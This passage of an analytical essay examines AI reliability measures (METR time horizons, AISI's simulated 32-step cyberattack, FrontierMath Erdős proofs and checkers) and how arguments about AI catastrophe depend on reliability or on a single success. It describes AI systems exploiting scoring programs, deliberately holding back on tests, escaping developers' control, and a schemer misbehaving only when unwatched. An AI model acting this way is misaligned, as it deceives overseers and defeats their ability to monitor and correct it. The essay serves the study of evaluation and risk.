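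chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR gives OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a LessWrong post by tdko. The first is more than five times as long as the second, and neither describes how long the model can work without help.

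These two numbers imply a β of about 0.8. By the formulas for repeated tries, a system needs a 93% success rate to have an even chance of succeeding ten times in a row, which corresponds on the curve to tasks of about 5 minutes. To have an even chance of at least one success in ten tries, it needs only a 6.7% success rate, which corresponds to tasks of about 58 hours.

But the tries aren't independent, so 58 hours is much too long. METR reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, ten tries would give at least one success on about 67% of the tasks and ten successes on about 33%. The formulas with r = 0.5 would give 99.9% and 0.1%.

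Some tasks need success rates well above 80%, and METR (2026) puts the figure at 98% or more for some where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Its fitted curve for GPT-5 would give about 30 seconds, but that figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than tests at that level.

By the January post's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. A statistical calculation gives a similar number, because a system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has just under a 5% chance of 299 successes in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

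The 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement of reliability either, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR tested this in a March post with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, so it drops below 80% sooner and below 50% later. METR also tried a statistical model in which all attempts at the same task share one success probability, which allows for the kind of dependence described above. The choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2.

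Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A small gain in reliability can therefore lengthen an 80% horizon considerably if the horizon falls in that range, as GPT-5's does.

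A test may also be able to measure one of the two horizons but not the other. Blockchain News, a secondary source, gives 3 hours 6 minutes as the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added this model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this growth doesn't carry over to real work. According to Naam, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

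### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI systems can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the model was the first to finish the simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

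"First to finish" means that at least one attempt succeeded, while "3 of 10" estimates a success rate. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both versions had the same success rate, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version could not complete it and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

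Success rates fall quickly in long chains of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failed step ended the attempt, a 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% success rate per step. A 60% chance would require 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the chance of finishing. Under these assumptions, an attempt with a 30% chance of finishing would complete 18 steps on average. The earlier version completed 22, so the real steps probably differ in difficulty, with harder ones late in the chain.

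Success on separate tasks can therefore be much higher than success on a chain. AISI also calculates 80% horizons for a set of narrower cyber tasks. Six of those tasks would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

A success rate also depends on how much computation the system may use. AISI limited each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because without that limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The simulated attacks had a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a higher limit to improve results further.

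The simulated networks in these tests have no active defenders, and the tests do not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, an early failure could alert the defenders and make every later attempt harder. The chance of at least one success would then be lower than the formula gives.

### Proofs that a computer can check

One success is enough when the task is a mathematical proof. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the scored run allows one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

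Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%), and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
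| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The single success on problem 548 settles the question for mathematicians as firmly as the six successes on problem 74, but the two results support very different predictions about what the model will do next. The model appears able to solve problems 74 and 126 reliably, while its result on problem 548 is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

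The success rates on the unsolved problems are similarly uncertain. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, two to five at each, and all failed. If the success rate were the same for every conjecture, the 172 failures would make a rate above 1.7% unlikely. But three failures on one conjecture are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% on that conjecture.

A solution counts toward the score only if it stays within the fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 in the scored run, but doing so cost $405, so it doesn't count toward the 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) excludes the later attempts from the score because their budgets and settings varied and some problems got more attempts than others. It still reports them because a solution is mathematically interesting however it was found.

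The scored run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly in response to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures. When the number of attempts is unknown, nobody can calculate a success rate or correct a score for the chance that one of many tries succeeded by luck. The proof needs no such correction, because its validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the system made.

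By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions come from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 are conjectures that have been solved at least once, so the count isn't a success rate for any system.

### The role of a checker

One success is enough if someone can recognize it, if the failures do little harm, and if the result lasts, as a proof does. Keeping the best of N runs depends on the same conditions. The average cost of one success is then

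(cost of a try + cost of checking it + (1 − r) × damage from a failure) ÷ r

If an AI system succeeds in 3% of tries, each try costs $300, checking costs almost nothing and failures do no damage, one success costs $10,000 on average. If each failure also did $50,000 of damage, for example by corrupting a company's records, the average would be about $1.6 million.

Checking answers usually takes work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which people graded the answers. Its second round needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, which again counts problems solved at least once. If only 3% of submissions were correct, referees would have to read about 33 for each correct one they found.

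A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is most misleading when success is rare. Suppose a system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and the checker accepts all correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × f)

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 97% chance of being correct when the system's success rate is 25%, 76% when it is 3%, and only 9% when it is 0.1%. Extra tries don't raise these chances, because they also give the checker more wrong answers to accept.

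FrontierMath Erdős therefore uses a program called Comparator, whose designers assumed that the system submitting a proof might try to cheat. It accepts a proof only if the statement matches the original exactly, the proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones, and every step passes Lean's core checking program. The remaining risks are bugs in those programs and mistakes in translating a conjecture into Lean. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean within the budget, so the 3% may understate the model's mathematical ability.

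Other tests of open problems have weaker checkers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one, HorizonMath, that accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known numerical value to high precision. A match is strong evidence but not proof, and an AI judge has to reject answers that just copy the number. METR's evaluators face a related problem, since a model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Software and people search METR's runs for this before the results count.

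A checker can also make a long chain of steps more reliable. If a system can detect a failed step and repeat it without harm, it needs only one success at each step, though it still needs a success at every step. With n steps, a success rate of s per try and at most m tries at each step,

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − s)^m)^n

A chain of 32 steps with s = 96.3% has a 30% chance of finishing with one try per step and a 99.8% chance with three. This again assumes independent tries. If the system makes the same mistake each time, or fails to notice it, the extra tries add nothing.

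*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes reporting the share of necessary checks done in time, separately for each type of requirement, so that many easy checks can't hide a missing one. This share measures only whether the checks happened, not how good they were. The paper also holds that the cost per success should include failed attempts, recovery and the time people spend on review.

Many tasks still have no automatic checker. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which include more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did better at coding than at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful.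 Running a model more times helps little in such a case, because people have to read every attempt and the success rate may be close to zero.

Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which makes them poor substitutes for human checkers. A model that judges its own work may overlook the mistakes it made when writing it.

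## Which notion of optimization do arguments about AI risk rely on?

Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also differ in whether one success is enough. Many of them concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual scenario also assumes the system keeps optimizing for that goal through a long series of actions. This is a claim about reliability, and the outcome score of a single result can't establish it. Other arguments need only one success, because a system that nearly always fails might still be dangerous if a single success would be irreversible.

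### Steering toward a goal

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* begins by predicting that, if he believes an agent is a powerful intelligence and knows something about its preferences, it will "steer reality into regions that are higher in" its preference ordering. He makes this prediction before the agent acts, so it is about the achieved distribution q. The formula that follows scores an outcome after the agent has acted and doesn't include q.

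Another of Yudkowsky's essays, on the website Read the Sequences, describes skill directly in terms of reliability. In it, he imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "Mr. G". The better he thinks Kasparov is relative to Mr. G, the more probability he puts on Kasparov winning, rather than on a draw or a win for Mr. G.

*Measuring Optimization Power* does link the score to prediction. Yudkowsky says that a message describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of future events, and that otherwise there is no benefit in treating the system as an optimizer. Suppose a chess program wins 99% of its games. An observer who knows nothing about the program and gives it even odds needs 1 bit per game to record whether it won. An observer who knows its goal and strength needs only 0.08 bits on average, which saves about 92 bits over 100 games. But someone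 who credits the lucky guesser at the lock with 20 bits of power, and therefore expects the next lock to open, ends up with a longer description. By this test, the argument from steering requires the divergence D(q‖p), which takes failures into account as well as successes.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into those two activities and gives a numerical score only for prediction. Suppose an AI's reward is the probability it assigned to whatever happened. If one outcome has an 80% chance, claiming to be certain of it earns 0.8 on average, while honestly reporting 80% and 20% earns 0.68. (The supplement says 0.64 because it leaves out the reward for the less likely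 outcome.) If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, honest reporting earns the most on average. The total reward is also the same whether two predictions are scored as one question or two.

Steering has no such score because the destination is a free choice. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. The supplement's example is Stockfish, a chess program that "funnels reality toward that singular end" of checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. This is a claim about reliability against many different replies, and one win over a weak player wouldn't support it. The supplement therefore avoids the gap in the 2008 essay, but only by leaving out the formula and putting no number on steering.

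Another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, argues that a precise definition of intelligence isn't necessary. It compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. This is a fair answer to the objection that a vague concept can't describe a real danger, but it doesn't help much with finding out how close a particular system is to being dangerous.

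*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects to defining intelligence to include steering, because any sufficiently intelligent system is then by definition an agent that shapes the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering also requires feedback, memory, a means of acting and persistent goals.

The objection is too strong, since the supplement treats the stock market as a predictor and Stockfish as a steerer. But the supplement also argues that very good prediction requires steering, because a scientist who needs better predictions has to design experiments and change the plan if, say, the magnets are too weak. That may be true, but we can't establish it by definition and have to check whether a system that predicts well also reaches goals when circumstances change.

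### Competence across many tasks

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in the comments he says he doesn't equate intelligence with some number of bits in one domain. Other arguments also start from breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Both definitions are close to Legg and Hutter's average over environments. They also concern reliability, because a lucky result in one environment barely changes the average.

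*Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is quoted in the book review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*. In the quoted passage, the paper argues that AI systems need a certain level of goal-directedness and general capability to do the ambitious tasks under discussion, and that this level is enough to cause a catastrophe if the system is misaligned. The reviewer doubts the premise about the tasks, has very different intuitions about which ones are necessary, and thinks neither side can explain the disagreement much better than by trading comparisons.

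Even if the premise is right, the failures that barely lower such an average may be the ones that matter. Suppose people try to stop the system in environments that make up 1% of the total weight. A system that earns no reward in those environments and the full reward everywhere else scores 0.99. A system that earns the full reward in those environments and 97% of it everywhere else scores about 0.97. The first system is more intelligent by this measure, but the argument is about systems like the second.

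A measure based on results also depends on effort. A child who is uninterested in a set of pattern puzzles will score below their ability, and so would an AI system that deliberately holds back. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system couldn't do better.

People who doubt the reliability of AI have a good case against risk arguments that require an AI to succeed many times in a row. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticized language models as unreliable, and METR's best-known time horizon counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time. A system with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, if the tasks were independent. A plan to outmanoeuvre people over several years would presumably involve far more than ten. But some risk arguments require only a single success, for which a 50% success rate is far more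 than enough, so this criticism doesn't apply to all of them.

### A rare plan or policy

Training a neural network is a search through a huge number of possible policies, and it may find one that does well in training but is dangerous in use. In this argument, whether the search finds a dangerous policy can depend on luck, even if the policy itself is completely reliable, like the earlier example of the machine that always dials a combination chosen by coin tosses. The risk depends on both the chance that training produces a dangerous policy and the chance that this policy then causes harm when it runs. Testing one trained system many times gives an estimate of the second probability but little information about the first.

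Sampling can search for plans in the same way. In an online exchange about the safety of AI-generated plans, an optimist asked why it matters whether 1% or 0.00000001% of plans are good. The optimist argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can add an optimizer to find the good ones, and that the two cases differ only in whether this takes 7 bits of optimization or 33. A sceptic replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours of thought, finding one good plan would take about 100,000 years. That figure assumes one good plan in 100 million, and at the optimist's one in 10 billion, it would take more than 11 million years.

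The optimist answered that training can make progress before any attempt succeeds, because judges can rank failures and reward the better ones. Researchers trained a system to do backflips this way, by asking people to compare its attempts. Judges can also point out which part of a plan is bad. The optimist thought that 33 bits was too low anyway, and gave a 50% range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits, but thought a method able to supply 100 bits was unlikely to then hit a fundamental obstacle.

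The sceptic mainly argued that a system that rarely succeeds may not be improvable into one that often does. A Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert loses for a structural reason, and it may not be possible to turn it into one that wins half of them, although the difference is only about 16 bits. Similarly, an AI system might come up with a safe plan "out of mostly luck", without a good way of generating safe plans. Some problems, such as reversing a hash function (a calculation that scrambles its input), also have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The optimist then restricted the claim to the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning.

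The sceptic is right that a good plan found by choosing the best of 10 billion isn't evidence of a dependable source. The choice gives that plan an outcome score of about 33 bits, but it doesn't change the generator's distribution, so finding the next good plan takes another 10 billion draws. Training on the chosen plans, or on comparisons between bad ones, can change the distribution, but this has to be tested for each kind of problem by measuring how often the generator produces good plans afterwards.

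Mistakes in judging the plans matter more when good plans are rare. Another participant imagined a judge who passes one in a million harmful plans. With 100 harmful plans for every good one, nearly everything the judge passes is good, but with 10^50, almost nothing is. The optimist replied that judges can double-check. Two checks that each miss one in 1,000 harmful plans supply about 20 bits of selection if their mistakes are independent, but only about 10 if they miss the same plans.

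The same participant also argued that highly effective plans are more likely to be harmful, because a complex world offers many ways to meet the stated requirements with unwanted side effects. Suppose only one plan in 10 billion is dangerous, and a search keeps the most effective one in a billion. If every dangerous plan is among those kept, a tenth of the kept plans are dangerous. The argument therefore depends on the share of selected plans that are dangerous, which can be high even when dangerous plans are rare overall.

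Self-improvement is another search that can keep its successes. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities. A system that proposes changes to its own code doesn't need to be right often if a good test filters the proposals, since each improvement stays in place for all later work. It still makes progress if the test also accepts some useless changes, but may not if the test accepts damaging ones.

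### One success that is irreversible

People may have to get control of a superintelligence right the first time. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the book's argument to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and unforeseen conditions seem to have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million. A space agency can build another lander, but people who have lost control of an AI system more capable than they are may not get another attempt.

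If a single success is enough to cause serious harm, a system could be dangerous even though it usually fails. Suppose an attempt to escape from its developers' control has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Ten test runs would show no success 99% of the time. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the developers would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. They would then need nearly 300,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate this with 95% confidence.

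The attempts may share a hidden condition, though, as test runs of the same task do. Suppose one computer network in ten has a flaw that gives the system a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are secure. The average chance is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen network succeed at least once only about 10% of the time. If each attempt is on a different network and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% again. If all the networks run the same software, so that either all or none have the flaw, that chance falls back to about 10%, but when the flaw is present, about ten attempts succeed on average, compared with one when the flaws are independent.

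People may also notice the failures. If the first noticed failure ends all further attempts, the chance of success falls quickly.

| Share of failures that people notice | Chance of at least one success in up to 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

This reply is strong for attempts that leave traces, such as attacks on a monitored network. It is weaker if people respond to a failure by fixing one flaw and letting the system continue. It also doesn't apply to attempts the system makes only in its own reasoning or in a simulation, where it could reject 999 bad plans and act only once if it can recognize a good one.

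A further reply is that taking control would require a long plan in which every step has to work. If a system has a 0.1% chance of completing 100 independent steps, its chance of completing 200 equally hard ones is one in a million, and even 1,000 attempts would give only a 0.1% chance of at least one success. But small gains in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole plan, as in the 32-step simulated attack. Raising the success rate per step from 93.3% to 96.6% brings the chance of completing 200 steps back up to 0.1%, so the length of the plan protects people only as long as the system's reliability at each step doesn't improve much.

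### Consistent and random errors

Whether many attempts would add up to anything also depends on why AI systems fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal fails in the same direction each time, while one that loses track of its task fails in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

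error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows the squared-error version of this calculation for a question with four options. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found similar patterns with both.

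| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A random option each time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Correct 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the last row, the error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model is right with probability r and otherwise always makes the same mistake, its bias² is 2(1 − r)² and its variance is 2r(1 − r), so the share due to variance is r. The measure therefore shows whether errors occur on questions the model usually gets right or on questions it always gets wrong, not how erratic the model is overall.

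The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Hägele and colleagues did the research that summer, according to their summary, so the results don't cover more recent systems.

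The clearest result is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion, and the main experiment shows only an association. Hägele and colleagues say that sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty. They partly addressed this by comparing answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as many were correct. But length may not be the cause here either, since a model may reason longer when it is unsure. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

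The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimization algorithm that moves step by step toward a function's lowest point. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. The models always chose their most probable next symbol, so the variance came from differences between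 starting points, not from chance within a run.

They also found that averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. With ten answers, the model in the last row of the table would have a variance of 0.018 and an error-incoherence of 47%. Averaging requires several attempts that leave the world unchanged, so it can't be used for irreversible actions.

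Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often look like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Such accidents can still be serious, and the argument that AI will cause them depends only on AI making harmful errors at some rate, whether or not the errors are consistent. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that they expect bias to dominate as a model improves if developers train it toward the wrong objective.

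RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a superintelligence could count as highly incoherent by this definition. A model with a tiny variance and a far smaller bias has an error-incoherence close to 100%, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The objection is correct, and the argument also has to account for total error. Suppose one model has an error of 10%, half of it from variance, and a better one has an error of 1%, with 90% from variance. The better model is more "incoherent", but its consistent error has fallen from 5% to 0.1%. That is good news about systematic misbehaviour, and it doesn't make the model less able to carry out a plan.

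RobertM also says that the small models in the optimization experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Another of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for the hasty blog post but defended the paper. He expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

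A system that hides its real goal is a difficult case for the measure. Sohl-Dickstein says that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it consistently achieves an outcome that people don't want. This is true if it misbehaves in nearly every run. But suppose it does its job except when it believes nobody is watching, which happens in one run out of 1,000. If each misbehaviour has the same result, the error-incoherence is 99.9%, although the system was pursuing one goal throughout. Outcomes alone can't distinguish this system from one that makes a random mistake in one run out of 1,000.

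The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system (its state changes step by step according to a rule), and almost no dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM quotes an AI-written reply that almost none produce grammatical English either. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said that developers have to work hard to get any such property. As in the dispute about baselines, the answer depends on p. Optimizers are extremely improbable if p is spread over all dynamical systems, but developers don't choose systems at random, so the relevant probability is the chance that their training methods produce an optimizer.

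An incoherent system may still cause harm. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. A system with four times the capability and half the coherence would then be twice as effective. A commenter under RobertM's post gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees but certainly more capable. Another commenter argued that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase for what AI companies hope to build, would have to pursue long-term goals coherently to get anything useful done. The question is then again about general competence and which tasks need it.

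### Arguments, quantities and evidence

| Argument | Quantity it needs | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system steers the world toward its own goal | Reliability in reaching one goal despite changed circumstances and resistance | Repeated runs from different starting points, with people or other systems trying to stop it |
| General competence makes a misaligned system dangerous | Success rates over many environments, especially those where people resist | Tests on unfamiliar tasks, reported by type of task and not only as an average |
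| Training produces a dangerous policy | The chance that a training run produces one, and how reliably that policy causes harm | Several separate training runs, with many tests of each resulting system |
| A search for effective plans selects a dangerous one | The share of dangerous plans among those selected | Careful review of a sample of the plans that pass the filter |
| AI systems improve themselves | The chance of at least one lasting improvement, and the error rate of the test that accepts changes | How many accepted changes still help on new tests |
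| One irreversible success is enough | The chance of at least one success over all attempts, allowing for shared causes and for detection | The number of attempts, the success rate for each kind of target, and the share of failures that people notice |
| Unpredictable errors cause accidents | The rate of harmful errors multiplied by the damage each one does | Incident rates in real use, counting consistent and random errors together |
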